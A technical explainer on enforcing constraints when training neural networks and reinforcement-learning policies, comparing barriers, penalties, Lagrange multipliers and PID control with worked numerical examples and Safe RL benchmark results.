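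This happens because plotting cos x against sin x gives a quarter circle that bulges away from the origin. Minimizing a weighted sum means sliding a straight line toward the origin until it last touches the curve, which here happens only at the ends. If the objective and the constraint function both curve upward, or are straight, a weight of λ* does make the constrained optimum a minimizer of the weighted sum. Neural networks rarely have this property, and the guarantee can be weak even when it holds. In the speed example, the correct speed ties with every other speed at w = 1.

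### Steep penalties on the same problem

Ramirez and colleagues exempt classical penalties, which act on violations of the limit rather than on g itself. The case ε = 0.5 shows how much this matters. The optimum is x = π/6 (about 0.524), where the objective is 0.866 and the multiplier λ* is 0.577.

A logarithmic barrier with μ = 0.01 settles at x = 0.503, where sin x is 0.482, which is under the limit. The objective there is 0.876, about 1% worse than the best possible. Forsgren and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. For small enough μ, the barrier has minimizers that approach a constrained optimum as μ shrinks, even if the problem is not convex. The main conditions are that the optimum is isolated from other solutions and that points strictly inside the limit lie arbitrarily close to the optimum.

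In this problem, the barrier works only if it is steep, with μ below about 0.065. With a larger μ, the shallower barrier outweighs the objective everywhere inside the limit, and the optimizer moves to x = 0, as it does when a fixed weight is too large.

The hinge penalty does better still. The loss cos x + α max(0, sin x − 0.5) falls to 0.866 at the optimum. Beyond that point the loss is concave, so the only other possible minimum is at the far end, where the loss is 0.5α. Every α above about 1.73 therefore gives exactly the right answer. A designer needs only an upper estimate of this threshold, whereas no fixed linear weight works. A quadratic penalty with ρ = 100 also comes close, exceeding the limit by about 0.006. The failure is therefore due to fixed linear weights rather than to steepness itself.

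A gradient method, however, does not compare distant minima. At x = π/2, sin x is flat, so the penalty has no slope there however large α is, while cos x still pushes x upward. That end therefore remains a local minimum, and an optimizer that starts too close to it gets stuck. With a maximum x of 1.57, this happens from any start above 1.11 for α = 2 and above 1.47 for α = 10. A steeper penalty narrows this range but does not eliminate it. The same could happen with a safety classifier whose score levels off near 1 for the worst outputs, because the training signal would be weakest for those outputs.

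The barrier has a smaller trap at the other end, where an optimizer that starts below about x = 0.021 with μ = 0.01 drifts to zero and stays there. Forsgren and colleagues acknowledge that in practice nobody can guarantee a solver has found the intended minimizer rather than another.

Plain multiplier updates fail on this problem too. When λ equals λ*, the loss cos x + λ(sin x − 0.5) has a curvature of −1.155 at the optimum. The optimum is therefore a local maximum of the loss, and gradient descent moves away from it. Ramirez and colleagues report that x either oscillates around the solution or stops at an end of the interval, depending on ε.

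The quadratic term in the augmented Lagrangian fixes this by adding curvature of ρ cos²x, which is 0.75ρ at the optimum. Once ρ exceeds 1.54, the optimum changes from a local maximum of the function being minimized to a local minimum. PI control has the same effect with an ω of that size. Ramirez and colleagues used PI control with an ω of 12 and recovered the correct x at every limit they tested, from 0.1 to 0.8.

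The strength needed, ω, depends on the solution, which the designer does not yet know. The required strength rises to 4.6 for ε = 0.8 and to 12 for ε = 0.9. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien show that choosing an enormous value would make the problem ill-conditioned, and they suggest raising ω during training with existing schedules for augmented Lagrangians.

### What each method needs

Besides a feasible start, a barrier requires accurate values of g. Steeper barriers require more accuracy because they let the optimizer settle closer to the limit. In the speed example with μ = 0.01, the vehicle stays 0.01 below the limit. If the speedometer has random errors with a standard deviation of 0.02, about 31% of readings will be above 1, where the logarithm is undefined. The feasible set must also have an interior, which rules out constraints of the form g = d.

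A logarithmic barrier also keeps rewarding distance from the limit, however far away the optimizer already is. Forsgren and colleagues give Powell's example of minimizing −1/(x² + 1) subject to x ≥ 1. The solution is x = 1, but the reward for distance grows without bound while the objective levels off at zero. A solver that starts far out can therefore keep moving away from the solution. The inverse barrier doesn't have this problem, because its value levels off too.

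De Marchi and Themelis (2025), in *A penalty barrier framework for nonconvex constrained optimization*, combine a barrier with a hinge penalty so that the optimizer doesn't need a feasible starting point. They relax the limit by an adjustable amount, add a penalty of α per unit of relaxation, and place a barrier at the relaxed limit. They then use a formula for the best amount of relaxation, which eliminates it as a variable. With a logarithmic barrier, the resulting function matches the ordinary barrier until g comes within μ/α of the limit, then continues as a straight line with slope α. The function is smooth and defined everywhere.

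In the speed example, this hybrid stops at 1 − μ from any starting speed if α exceeds 1. Like the hinge penalty, it fails when the reward grows faster than α per unit of speed. De Marchi and Themelis prefer the hybrid to an augmented Lagrangian partly because an augmented Lagrangian is sensitive to the starting values of its multipliers.

Quadratic and hinge penalties work from an infeasible start, but the designer has to know what scale to set them at. A hinge weight must exceed λ*, which is measured in units of objective per unit of g and changes whenever the reward does. For a quadratic penalty, the violation is roughly λ*/ρ. *Lagrange multipliers in Maximum likelihood estimations and Least squares problems with Constraints* (2026) likewise finds that a moderate ρ can work well when the true multipliers are small. A designer who lacks an estimate of λ* can run a learned multiplier first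 and use the value it settles at. If the multiplier never stops growing, the constraint is probably impossible to satisfy.

Using learned multipliers means tolerating temporary violations, which are usually harmless in a simulator but may be unacceptable on a physical robot. The violations can also persist to the end of training. Wiedemann and colleagues fitted a small network to noisy data under the constraint that its output never decrease. They ran each method 100 times and checked the constraint at 10,000 points. The augmented Lagrangian produced 73 runs without a violation, while plain multipliers and a hinge penalty whose weight rose during training produced 2 each. Plain multipliers also violated the constraint at more points than the hinge penalty did, with an average of 2% compared with 0.6%.

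Wiedemann and colleagues attribute the problem to what happens after the network satisfies the constraint. The penalty's gradient is then zero and the multiplier decays to zero, so later updates can push the network back over the limit before either one responds. The violations were small and would not matter for many purposes. Still, the result is a reason for some caution about the advice of Ramirez and colleagues, who consider plain multiplier updates a reasonable first choice for large networks and recommend damping if they oscillate.

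Two methods had no violations in any of the 100 runs. Wiedemann and colleagues' own method trains a second network whose output cannot be negative and pulls the first network's slope toward that output, so a corrective gradient remains even when the constraint holds. The other method uses an architecture that can represent only increasing functions, and it fitted the data more accurately than any of the penalty or multiplier methods.

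Ramirez and colleagues also advise building a constraint into the model wherever its structure allows. In the speed example, a designer could reset x to 1 whenever a step takes it higher, or write x as 1 − z² and train z, so that no value of z gives a speed above the limit. Few limits on behavior have such a simple form. When a constraint depends on data, no penalty or multiplier ensures that a limit met on the training examples will hold on new ones.

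| Situation | Method to choose | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A simple formula describes the allowed values | Build the limit into the model, or cap the value after each step | Few limits on behavior are this simple |
| Training can start inside the limit, g is exact, and violations during training are unacceptable | Logarithmic or inverse barrier with a small μ | A large step can jump across the limit |
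| g is exact, but training may start outside the limit | Hybrid of barrier and hinge penalty | The reward can outgrow α |
| The designer has a reliable upper estimate of λ* | Hinge penalty with a weight well above it | The limit fails abruptly if the reward outgrows the weight |
| A small permanent violation is acceptable | Quadratic penalty | The violation grows with the reward |
| The scale is unknown or g is noisy, and violations during training are harmless | Augmented Lagrangian, or a multiplier with PI control | It reacts only after a violation, and ρ or ω needs tuning |
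| The quantity is a preference without a firm limit | Fixed linear weight | It aims at no particular level |

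## Setting the steepness without stalling or destabilizing training

After choosing a barrier, a designer has to set its weight, μ. In the speed example the vehicle settles at 1 − μ, so a smaller μ leaves less of the permitted speed unused. The drawback is that during training, a very steep barrier can slow progress on everything else, or the optimizer can jump over it.

### The cost to the other variables

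With a logarithmic barrier, the loss in the speed example is −x + ½y² − μ log(1 − x), where x is the speed and y is the steering error. The curvature, or the rate at which the slope changes, is 1 everywhere in the steering direction. In the speed direction it is μ/(1 − x)², which equals 1/μ at the optimum, x = 1 − μ. The condition number, the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest, is therefore 1/μ there. Mathematicians call a problem with a large condition number ill-conditioned.

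Gradient descent uses a single learning rate η for both variables. Close to the optimum, each step multiplies the remaining error in a direction of curvature k by 1 − ηk. If ηk is more than 2, the error changes sign and grows at every step. The curvature in the speed direction is 1/μ, so η must be below 2μ for the speed to converge. Setting η to μ is best for the speed because it makes the factor zero, but the steering error then shrinks by only a fraction μ per step. Shrinking it a hundredfold takes about 4.6/μ steps (4.6 ≈ ln 100), or about 460 steps for μ = 0.01 and 46,000 for μ = 0.0001. Without the barrier, a learning rate of 1 would remove the steering error in one step.

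Raising the learning rate to save time can break the limit. With μ = 0.01 and η = 0.1, a vehicle that starts at a speed of 0.5 reaches 1.03 on the sixth step, past the limit of 1. The logarithm is undefined there, but the formula for its slope, μ/(1 − x), still gives a number with the wrong sign. A program that uses this number without checking raises the speed to 1.16 on the next step. In this example, any learning rate below 4μ keeps the speed below the limit, although between 2μ and 4μ the speed bounces around without settling.

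The safe learning rate also depends on how hard the objective pushes. If it pushes ten times harder, the vehicle should settle ten times closer to the limit, where the curvature is 100 times larger, so the largest stable learning rate falls by a factor of 100. Suppose μ and η are both 0.01 and the vehicle is at rest at 0.99 when the optimizer finds a way to earn ten times the reward. The objective now pushes with a force of 10 and the barrier pushes back with a force of 1, so the next step takes the speed to 1.08, past the limit of 1. The barrier is steep enough to stop the vehicle at 0.999, but the step jumps over that point without the optimizer evaluating the slope there.

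### Why mathematicians abandoned barriers and then returned

Ill-conditioning nearly ended the use of barriers. Anthony Fiacco and Garth McCormick worked out much of the theory in the 1960s. Late in the decade, Freerk Lootsma and Walter Murray independently showed that the condition number of a barrier function grows without bound as the method approaches the solution. According to Forsgren and colleagues, this caused serious anxiety just as other methods appeared, including the augmented Lagrangian, that seemed faster and did not have the problem. Gould (1986), in *On the Accurate Determination of Search Directions for Simple Differentiable Penalty Functions*, recalls that people thought the effect was catastrophic, and that simple penalties and barriers fell from favor during the 1970s. Margaret Wright (2005), in *The interior-point revolution in optimization*, writes that newer methods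 displaced barriers "nearly to the point of oblivion".

The revival came from linear programming, where the objective and constraints are linear. In 1984 Narendra Karmarkar announced a method for these problems that was 50 times faster than the simplex method, which had dominated since 1947. A year later, researchers showed that his method was formally equivalent to a logarithmic barrier method. Barriers came back into use, and mathematicians had to ask whether the old worry had been justified.

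Forsgren and colleagues conclude that classical barrier methods have a serious flaw, but that it isn't ill-conditioning. These methods use Newton's method, which in effect divides the slope in each direction by the curvature in that direction. In the speed example, this division removes the steering error in one step, whatever the value of μ. The fear about ill-conditioning was that rounding errors would ruin the calculation when the curvatures differed enormously.

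The speed example shows why they usually don't. With μ = 10⁻⁸, the gap 1 − x is also about 10⁻⁸. A standard computer stores x to about 16 digits, which leaves only about 8 accurate digits in the gap. The calculated slope of the barrier is therefore wrong by about 10⁻⁸. Newton's method then divides by the curvature, 10⁸, so the error in the step is about 10⁻¹⁶, no worse than the rounding error in x. The largest errors occur in the steep direction, where dividing by the curvature shrinks them. Forsgren and colleagues show that the same generally holds near a well-behaved solution, provided the method doesn't go unusually close to the boundary.

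Gould had proposed to avoid ill-conditioning by solving a larger set of equations whose additional unknowns approach the Lagrange multipliers. The condition number of this larger system does not normally grow as μ shrinks. Forsgren and colleagues doubt that such reformulations give more accurate steps, since the inputs contain rounding errors of much the same size. In *Effects of Finite-Precision Arithmetic on Interior-Point Methods for Nonlinear Programming*, Stephen Wright (2001) found that rounding also has little effect on primal-dual methods, the most popular modern descendants of barrier methods, until the remaining distance to the solution is nearly as small as the computer's precision.

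### The bad step after each cut in μ

A classical barrier method solves the problem for one value of μ, reduces μ, and solves it again starting from the previous solution. The method's serious flaw is in the first step after each reduction.

Suppose the vehicle is at its optimum of 0.99 for μ = 0.01, and the method cuts μ to 0.001. At that speed, the slope of the new loss is −1 + 0.001/0.01 = −0.9, and its curvature is 0.001/0.01² = 10. Newton's method divides the slope by the curvature and raises the speed by 0.09, to 1.08. This step is nine times the distance to the limit, which was 0.01 away. It matches the general result of Forsgren and colleagues that cutting μ by a factor r produces a step of about r − 1 times that distance.

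The new optimum is 0.999, so the correct step was 0.009. Newton's method overshoots because it treats the curvature as constant at its current value of 10, but the curvature rises to 1,000 at the new optimum. Cutting μ by less than half would keep the step inside the limit, but progress would be slow.

One fix is to multiply the step by the ratio of the new μ to the old one, which here gives the correct step, 0.09 × 0.1 = 0.009. Primal-dual methods are a more general fix. They treat the multiplier λ as a separate unknown and require λ(1 − x) to equal μ. In the speed example, λ is already at its correct value of 1, so the method reaches a gap of 0.001 in one step. Solvers for linear and quadratic programs also commonly limit the initial step to 99% of the distance to the boundary.

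### Training on noisy batches

Little of this reassurance carries over to neural networks. Newton's method needs a curvature for every pair of parameters, and a network with a billion parameters has about half a quintillion pairs. Developers therefore use first-order methods, which use only gradients and again need 4.6/μ steps.

Barriers are also harder to use with stochastic gradients, which are estimated from random batches of data. *Single-Loop Deterministic and Stochastic Interior-Point Algorithms for Nonlinearly Constrained Optimization* (Curtis, Jiang and Wang, 2024) explains why few researchers had combined the two. A barrier method normally cuts μ once it has nearly solved the current problem, but checking this requires an exact gradient. Many solvers also evaluate the objective exactly to test each proposed step. Convergence proofs for stochastic methods usually assume that gradients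 are bounded and change at a limited rate, but a barrier violates both assumptions. *Log Barriers for Safe Non-convex Black-box Optimization* (2019) warns that gradient methods may become unstable near the boundary and need exponentially small steps.

Curtis and colleagues allow noise in the objective but assume exact values for the constraint. Noise in the constraint is more damaging. For example, at μ = 0.01, the speedometer with a standard error of 0.02 put nearly a third of its readings above the limit. Averaging 25 readings per step reduces this to about 0.6%, or about six failures in every thousand steps.

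Noisy readings just below the limit can also distort the barrier's slope. If noise makes the gap look like 0.00001, the calculated slope is 1,000, although the true slope is 1. Usmanova, As and colleagues (2022) point out in *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning* that such an estimate is biased and can be heavy-tailed, with extreme values much more common than under a normal distribution.

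Usmanova and colleagues calculate how much data a stable estimate requires. The gap at the optimum is about μ, so an error of e in the measured gap changes the slope μ/gap by about e/μ. They want the slope's error to be at most μ, so e must be at most μ². Because averaging n readings reduces the error only by a factor of √n, the number of readings per step grows as 1/μ⁴. For the speedometer, that means 40,000 readings per step at μ = 0.01 and 400 million at μ = 0.001. A designer who can tolerate a 10% error in the slope needs only 400 and 40,000, but the number still rises a hundredfold for each tenfold cut in μ.

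### How Adam-type optimizers respond to a spike

A slope of 1,000 would move plain gradient descent 1,000 times as far as usual, but an Adam-type optimizer only a few times as far. The two running averages that limit its steps also make the effects of the spike last. In the form that Fong and Yang (2026), in *Adam at the Edge of Stability*, analyze, with the usual settings of 0.9 and 0.999, the averages change with every gradient G as follows:

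m ← 0.9m + 0.1G

v ← 0.999v + 0.001G²

The optimizer then moves the parameter by η·m/√v, against the direction of m. (A tiny constant prevents division by zero.)

Suppose the gradient has had a size of 1 for a long time, always pushing the speed up. Both averages then have a size of 1, and each step has length η, a "normal step". Then one noisy batch gives a gradient of 1,000 in the opposite direction. The first average becomes 0.1 × 1,000 − 0.9 = 99.1. The second becomes about 1,001, and its square root is 31.6. The speed falls by 99.1/31.6, or about 3 normal steps. The first average takes over 40 steps to fade, and by then the total downward push is about 30 normal steps.

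The second average fades much more slowly. Ordinary gradients of size 1 now produce updates about 32 times smaller than before, and these updates take about 5,800 training steps to recover to half their normal size. The table shows the same calculation for other spikes.

| Size of the spike | Immediate push, in normal steps | Total push, in normal steps | Later steps are smaller by a factor of | Steps until half the normal length |
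|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.7 | 21 | 3.3 | 1,200 |
| 1,000 | 3.1 | 30 | 32 | 5,800 |
| 10,000 | 3.2 | 31 | 316 | 10,400 |

A larger spike mainly makes the stall deeper and longer. In the speed example, the stall would not affect the steering error, which has its own running averages. But in a neural network, most parameters can affect both the task and the constrained quantity, so one near-violation can slow learning of the task for thousands of steps.

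### Normalization and clipping

Advantage normalization, a common step in reinforcement learning, has a similar effect within a batch. An action's advantage is how much better it turned out than expected. Normalization subtracts the batch's average advantage from each value and divides by the standard deviation, so the scale of the rewards doesn't matter.

If half of the ordinary actions in a batch of 1,000 have an advantage of 1, the other half have −1, and a steep penalty gives one violation −1,000, the standard deviation is about 32. After normalization, the violation has an advantage of about −32, and the gap between good and bad ordinary actions shrinks from 2 to 0.06. A penalty of 10,000 still leaves the violation at about −32, because no value in a batch of 1,000 can be more than about 32 standard deviations from the average, but it shrinks the gap between ordinary actions to 0.006.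 This stall ends with the next batch that has no violation, unlike the stall under an Adam-type optimizer.

Gradient clipping shrinks the whole gradient whenever its length exceeds a threshold. In the speed example, suppose the steering error is 1, the threshold is 1, and a noisy reading gives the barrier a slope of 1,000. Clipping divides the gradient by about 1,000. This reduces the push away from the limit to about 1, as it would be for a far shallower barrier, and reduces the steering correction on that step to about 0.001.

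Clipping still protects against enormous jumps, so removing it is rarely the right fix. Clipping the total gradient preserves its direction, so the speed still moves away from the limit. If the program instead clips only the barrier's gradient, at some value c, the barrier behaves near the limit like a hinge penalty of slope c. The speed then passes the limit if the objective's gradient toward it exceeds c, however small μ is. Clipping also doesn't guarantee that a step stays within the limit. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a threshold of 1, a step can be 0.1 long, ten times the gap that a barrier with μ = 0.01 leaves between the speed and the limit.

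### Evidence from networks at the edge of stability

Experiments on neural networks suggest that training leaves little room for additional curvature. In 2021, Cohen and colleagues tracked the sharpness of networks, the largest curvature of the loss in any direction, during gradient descent on the full dataset. *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) summarizes their finding that sharpness first rises and then hovers around 2/η, the level at which a step of size η begins to overshoot by more than it corrects. Researchers call this the edge of stability.

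*A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) reports that sharpness rises only if it starts below the level at which it would stabilize and the effective learning rate allows the increase. Still, a network that reaches the edge of stability on its task alone has no room for a barrier that adds curvature in the directions that are already sharpest.

Where the barrier balances the objective, it adds curvature of roughly λ²L²/μ, where λ is the slope of the barrier with respect to the constrained quantity and L is the length of that quantity's gradient with respect to the network's parameters. In the speed example both are 1, which gives 1/μ. With λ = 1, L = 10 and a learning rate of 0.001, plain gradient descent becomes unstable if μ is below 0.05. This estimate ignores the curvature of the task and of the constraint itself, which can lower or raise this threshold.

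Adam-type optimizers have their own stability threshold. It applies to the curvature after the optimizer rescales each parameter, and it equals 38/η at the usual momentum setting of 0.9, where η is the learning rate. Fong and Yang explain why training stays near such a boundary. If the rescaled curvature along the gradient is too large, the parameters overshoot and the gradients grow. This raises the running average of squared gradients, which shortens the steps and restores stability. The gradients then shrink, the average falls, and the steps lengthen until training returns to the boundary. Fong and Yang proved versions of this for simple quadratic problems and observed it in several kinds of network, including the language model GPT-2 medium.

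The feedback helps an Adam-type optimizer handle steepness better than plain gradient descent. For a single parameter with constant curvature, Fong and Yang's equations allow a cycle in which the parameter alternates between two points, each about η/38 from the optimum, whatever the curvature. With η = 0.001, that distance is under 0.00003, far smaller than the gap of 0.01 that a barrier with μ = 0.01 leaves. So if the program can measure the constraint exactly, a steep barrier may cause only a small oscillation. However, the experiments mostly used full datasets and did not involve barriers, and noise near a barrier produces the spikes described above.

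### Signs of excess steepness

The clearest warning sign is a batch whose measured g exceeds the limit d. The share of such batches shows how close the run is to failure. Another sign is a jump in the optimizer's running average of squared gradients after a near-violation, followed by a long flat stretch in the task score. If clipping applies on nearly every step, the optimizer is no longer responding to the steepness the designer chose.

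Gradients that repeatedly reverse direction suggest that the parameters are bouncing across a steep valley. Fong and Yang found such reversals in ordinary training with Adam-type optimizers, so they indicate a problem with the barrier only if g also oscillates. Fong and Yang also found that averaging the parameters over recent steps suppressed the oscillation and often lowered the loss. A designer can try averaging the parameters of a constrained model, but has to check g again for the averaged parameters.

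Kervadec, Dolz and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Deep Networks*, tracked the percentage of satisfied constraints that remained satisfied after the next pass through the data. A low value means that training keeps undoing its own corrections. They also recorded runaway steepness in one multiplier method, designed so that the multipliers could only rise, where the average multiplier for one constraint went from zero to 350 million in 200 passes. The constraints competed, so each increase in one multiplier made it harder to satisfy the rest, and the resulting model was useless.

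### Tightening gradually

The standard remedy is to start with a shallow barrier and steepen it in stages. In the speed example, if μ starts at 0.1 and falls to 0.0001 in three tenfold cuts, with the learning rate always equal to μ, the steering error shrinks a hundredfold in the first 44 steps. After each cut, the speed needs about 13 more steps to bring the gap within 2% of its new value. The total is 83 steps, compared with 46,000 when μ is 0.0001 from the start.

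The saving is so large because the best steering doesn't depend on μ. The vehicle learns it while the barrier is shallow and doesn't have to relearn it as the barrier steepens. In a neural network, satisfying a tighter constraint usually means changing parameters that the task also uses, so some of the learning has to happen late, when the learning rate is smallest.

The designer also has to decide when to cut μ. Curtis and colleagues use a fixed schedule and keep every step at least a set distance inside the limit, shrinking that distance in proportion to μ. Their method extends the one in *A Stochastic-Gradient-based Interior-Point Algorithm for Solving Smooth Bound-Constrained Optimization Problems* (2023), which handled only upper and lower bounds on each variable. *A Trust-Region Interior-Point Stochastic Sequential Quadratic Programming Method* (2026) instead cuts μ only when a noisy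 estimate indicates that training has nearly solved the current problem. This test adapts to slow progress but, unlike the simpler fixed schedule, can get stuck waiting for the estimate to improve.

### Limiting each step

The optimizer can also adjust its step size to the remaining gap to the limit. Usmanova and colleagues choose the step size so that no step uses more than half of the gap left after subtracting a safety margin for measurement error. For the vehicle at 0.99 whose reward suddenly rises tenfold, this rule would allow speeds of 0.995, 0.9975 and 0.99875 on the next three steps, instead of a jump to 1.08. At 0.99875, the barrier's slope is 8, close to the objective's slope. *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes* (2023) applies the same principle to reinforcement learning.

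Usmanova and colleagues proved that every step under this rule stays feasible with high probability. The proof requires a starting point inside the limit and a known bound on how quickly the constraint's slope can change. Designers seldom have a reliable bound for a large network, and an overly cautious one makes the steps shorter than necessary.

### Extending the barrier past the limit

The hybrid of a barrier and a hinge penalty continues past the limit as a straight line, so it avoids undefined values on noisy batches. Kervadec and colleagues use an early version with the hinge weight α set to 1/μ, so the straight part begins when g comes within μ² of the limit d.

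The line also limits the size of spikes, since the slope never exceeds 100 for μ = 0.01. As the table of spikes shows, an Adam-type optimizer reacts to a spike of 100 with almost the same immediate step as to a spike of 1,000, but its later steps are only 3.3 times smaller, instead of 32 times. The problem is still ill-conditioned, because the curvature is still 1/μ at the optimum and rises to 1/μ³ just before the straight part begins.

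Kervadec and colleagues tested the method on outlining the prostate in MRI scans from 50 patients, steepening the barrier gradually during training. The networks learned from constraints, such as a range for the size of the region, instead of full outlines. Scores measured overlap with the true outline, with 1 being perfect. In a task with many competing constraints derived from a box around the prostate, the barrier scored 0.813, while a quadratic penalty and two multiplier methods scored zero. In an easier task, with a size constraint and a few labeled points, the barrier scored 0.823 and the multiplier methods scored between 0.740 and 0.790.

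The barrier lengthened training by at most 5%, compared with nearly 25% for two of the multiplier methods. The results favor a gradually steepened, extended barrier over undamped multipliers, but the comparison did not include PI control or an augmented Lagrangian. The limits came from the true outlines, so they were more accurate than most designers could expect.

### Rescaling, or avoiding steepness altogether

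Ill-conditioning depends on the units of the variables. If the designer measures speed in units of √μ, the curvature along speed at the optimum falls from 1/μ to 1, matching the curvature along steering error. Giving speed a learning rate of μ and steering error a rate of 1 has the same effect. Adam-type optimizers make roughly this adjustment, but only parameter by parameter. If the constraint involved the sum of speed and steering error, the steep direction would run diagonally between them, and no choice of separate rates would remove the ill-conditioning. Constraints on a network's behavior typically depend on many parameters, so they resemble the diagonal case.

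The designer can also add a multiplier so that the barrier doesn't have to be steep. Forsgren and colleagues describe modified barriers, which add −μλ log(1 + (d − g)/μ) to the loss, where λ is an estimate of the Lagrange multiplier. In the speed example with λ = 1, the modified barrier gives a speed of exactly 1 for any μ. The designer can therefore use μ = 1, which makes both curvatures 1 and removes the ill-conditioning.

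The correct λ is unknown at the start, so the method finds it by solving the problem repeatedly. If λ starts at 0.5 with μ = 1, the speed x settles at 1.5, above the limit of 1. The method then divides λ by 1 + (1 − x)/μ, which is 0.5 here, so λ becomes 1 and the next solution is correct. The limit can be violated while λ is wrong because a modified barrier puts its wall at d + μ instead of at the limit d. Forsgren and colleagues caution that the modified barrier method may be inefficient for constraints that must hold at all times.

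## Training policies under constraints: what the experiments found

In the speed example, the program could calculate the constrained quantity exactly, but it can only estimate a policy's average cost, by running the policy for a few episodes and averaging their costs. This estimate is noisy, and it goes out of date as soon as the next update changes the policy. Much of the difference between the methods comes from how they use it.

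### How each method changes the policy update

Most of the methods build on proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO runs the current policy to collect a batch of episodes, then raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected and lowers that of the rest. To keep updates small, it gives no extra credit for changing a probability by more than about 20% on one batch. A constrained version also estimates each action's cost advantage, which is how much the cost that followed the action exceeded the expected cost. The update then uses the reward advantage minus w times the cost advantage.

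The methods differ mainly in how they set the weight w. The table uses the formulas from *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026). J is the policy's average cost, d is the limit, and L is the length of the cost's gradient with respect to the policy's parameters.

| Method | Weight w on the cost advantage |
|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | λ, which changes by η(J − d) after each batch and never falls below zero |
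| PID control of the multiplier | K_P(J − d) + K_I × (running sum of J − d) + K_D × (latest rise in J), never below zero |
| Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) | calculated afresh for each update, so that the predicted cost meets the limit |
| Interior-point Policy Optimization (IPO) | 1/(t(d − J)) |
| P3O | κ if the predicted cost exceeds d, otherwise 0 |
| EPO | 0 inside the limit; outside it, a constant plus a term proportional to the excess, both growing during training |
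| CSPO | λ inside the limit; λ + α(J − d)/L² outside it |

PPO-Lagrangian is the plain multiplier method. IPO adds a logarithmic barrier to PPO. Its parameter t equals 1/μ, so a larger t makes the barrier steeper. P3O uses a hinge penalty, which acts only when the limit is exceeded and is exact once κ is at least as large as the true multiplier λ*. EPO's penalty also acts only beyond the limit, and a separate network adjusts the balance between its constant and proportional parts.

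CPO, from 2017, restricts each policy update. It approximates the reward and the cost as linear functions around the current policy and looks for the best new policy within a small distance δ of the old one, called the trust region. The new policy's approximated cost must not exceed the limit d. If no policy in the region meets the limit, CPO ignores the reward and takes the step that lowers the cost fastest. A variant called PCPO first takes the best step for the reward, then moves to the nearest policy that meets the limit.

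CSPO adds a correction to the multiplier that depends on L, the sensitivity of the cost to the parameters. For small steps, the distance back to the limit is about (J − d)/L, where J is the cost and d is the limit. The correction moves the parameters by a fraction α of that distance, multiplied by the learning rate. An ordinary quadratic penalty pushes by ρ(J − d)L, so it pushes hardest where the cost is steepest and a step is most likely to overshoot, while CSPO pushes most gently there. CSPO's push also stays the same if the designer measures the cost in different units.

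### Early results

In the first large comparison, the more sophisticated method did worse. In 2019, Ray, Achiam and Amodei's *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* introduced Safety Gym, in which simulated robots earn reward for reaching goals, pressing buttons or pushing boxes and incur a cost for touching hazards. The researchers ran several algorithms in 18 environments with three random seeds each. The table gives the average results, scaled so that unconstrained PPO scores 1.

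| Algorithm | Return | Violation of the limit at the end | Cost rate over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.240 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |

TRPO is an older relative of PPO that uses an explicit trust region. The multiplier methods removed about 98% of the excess cost, while CPO removed about 41%. OpenAI's announcement of the benchmark, *Safety Gym*, notes that this overturned an earlier result. Achiam had led the development of CPO, so the finding went against his own method.

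The multipliers won under a rule that ranks every agent that meets the limit above any agent that breaks it, but they also lost between two thirds and three quarters of the return. A designer who could tolerate some violations might have preferred CPO.

CPO has a theoretical guarantee, but the guarantee allows some excess. OmniSafe's *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, from the documentation of a software library for safe reinforcement learning, gives the worst case after an update:

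J ≤ d + √(2δ) · γ · ε/(1 − γ)²

Here γ is the discount factor and ε is the new policy's largest expected cost advantage in any state. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, both common settings, the allowance is about 1,400ε. If each step has a cost of at most 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 100, so the bound rules nothing out when ε is above about 0.07.

*IPO* (Liu, Ding and Liu, 2019) tested the barrier method on three simulated robot tasks and a grid world, with ten runs each. In one task, a robot collected apples and had to avoid bombs, with a limit of 0.1 bombs per episode. IPO reached higher rewards than CPO on all three robot tasks, with lower values of the constrained quantity. It also did better than a multiplier method overall, but this is weak evidence because on one task the multiplier started from settings that the researchers considered bad.

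When the bomb limit was loosened to 1, CPO's average rose to about 1, while IPO's fell to about 0.25 with almost the same reward as an unconstrained policy. This matches the formulas, because CPO ignores the cost as long as the limit holds, while a logarithmic barrier keeps rewarding distance from the limit.

Liu and colleagues also give an upper bound on the reward lost by using the barrier. Where the barrier balances the reward, its weight 1/(t(d − J)) acts as a multiplier, and multiplying it by the slack d − J gives 1/t. With m constraints, the loss of reward is then at most m/t. In their experiments, a larger t raised both the reward and the cost, and slowed convergence. Because reward and cost rose consistently with t, they could find a good value of t by repeatedly halving the range.

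The proof treats a point where the gradient is zero as a minimum, which is correct for convex problems but not in general. The earlier problem of minimizing cos x subject to sin x ≤ 0.5 is a counterexample. With μ = 0.05 (t = 20), the barrier settles where the objective is 0.926, which is 0.060 worse than the best allowed value of 0.866 and exceeds the bound m/t of 0.05. The bound may be closer to the truth for large networks. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 proof that constrained reinforcement learning lacks the mismatch between weighted sums and constraints that makes the bound fail in the cosine problem.

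### Why multipliers oscillate, and the PID remedy

Safety Gym measured average violations, which don't show how the cost changes during training. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) found that with a plain multiplier the cost overshot or oscillated in most Safety Gym environments. This is the same cycle as in the speed example. The multiplier is a running sum of past violations, which engineers call integral control, and it typically peaks a quarter cycle after the cost does.

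An equation for that example shows how damping works. With learning rates of 0.1 for the speed x and the multiplier, and a weight ω on the latest change in x, the updates approximately follow

x″ + 0.1ωx′ + 0.01(x − 1) = 0

where the primes are rates of change per training step. This is the equation of a weight on a spring, and the middle term is friction. It is just strong enough to prevent any swing when ω = 2, the value found earlier. In a neural network, the curvature of the loss supplies some friction of its own, but where that curvature is negative it makes the swings grow.

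Stooke and colleagues added two terms to the multiplier, λ. The proportional term, with gain K_P, damps oscillations, as in PI control. The derivative term, with gain K_D, responds to a rising cost before the cost reaches the limit. They also divided the whole policy update by 1 + λ so that a large multiplier doesn't produce enormous steps.

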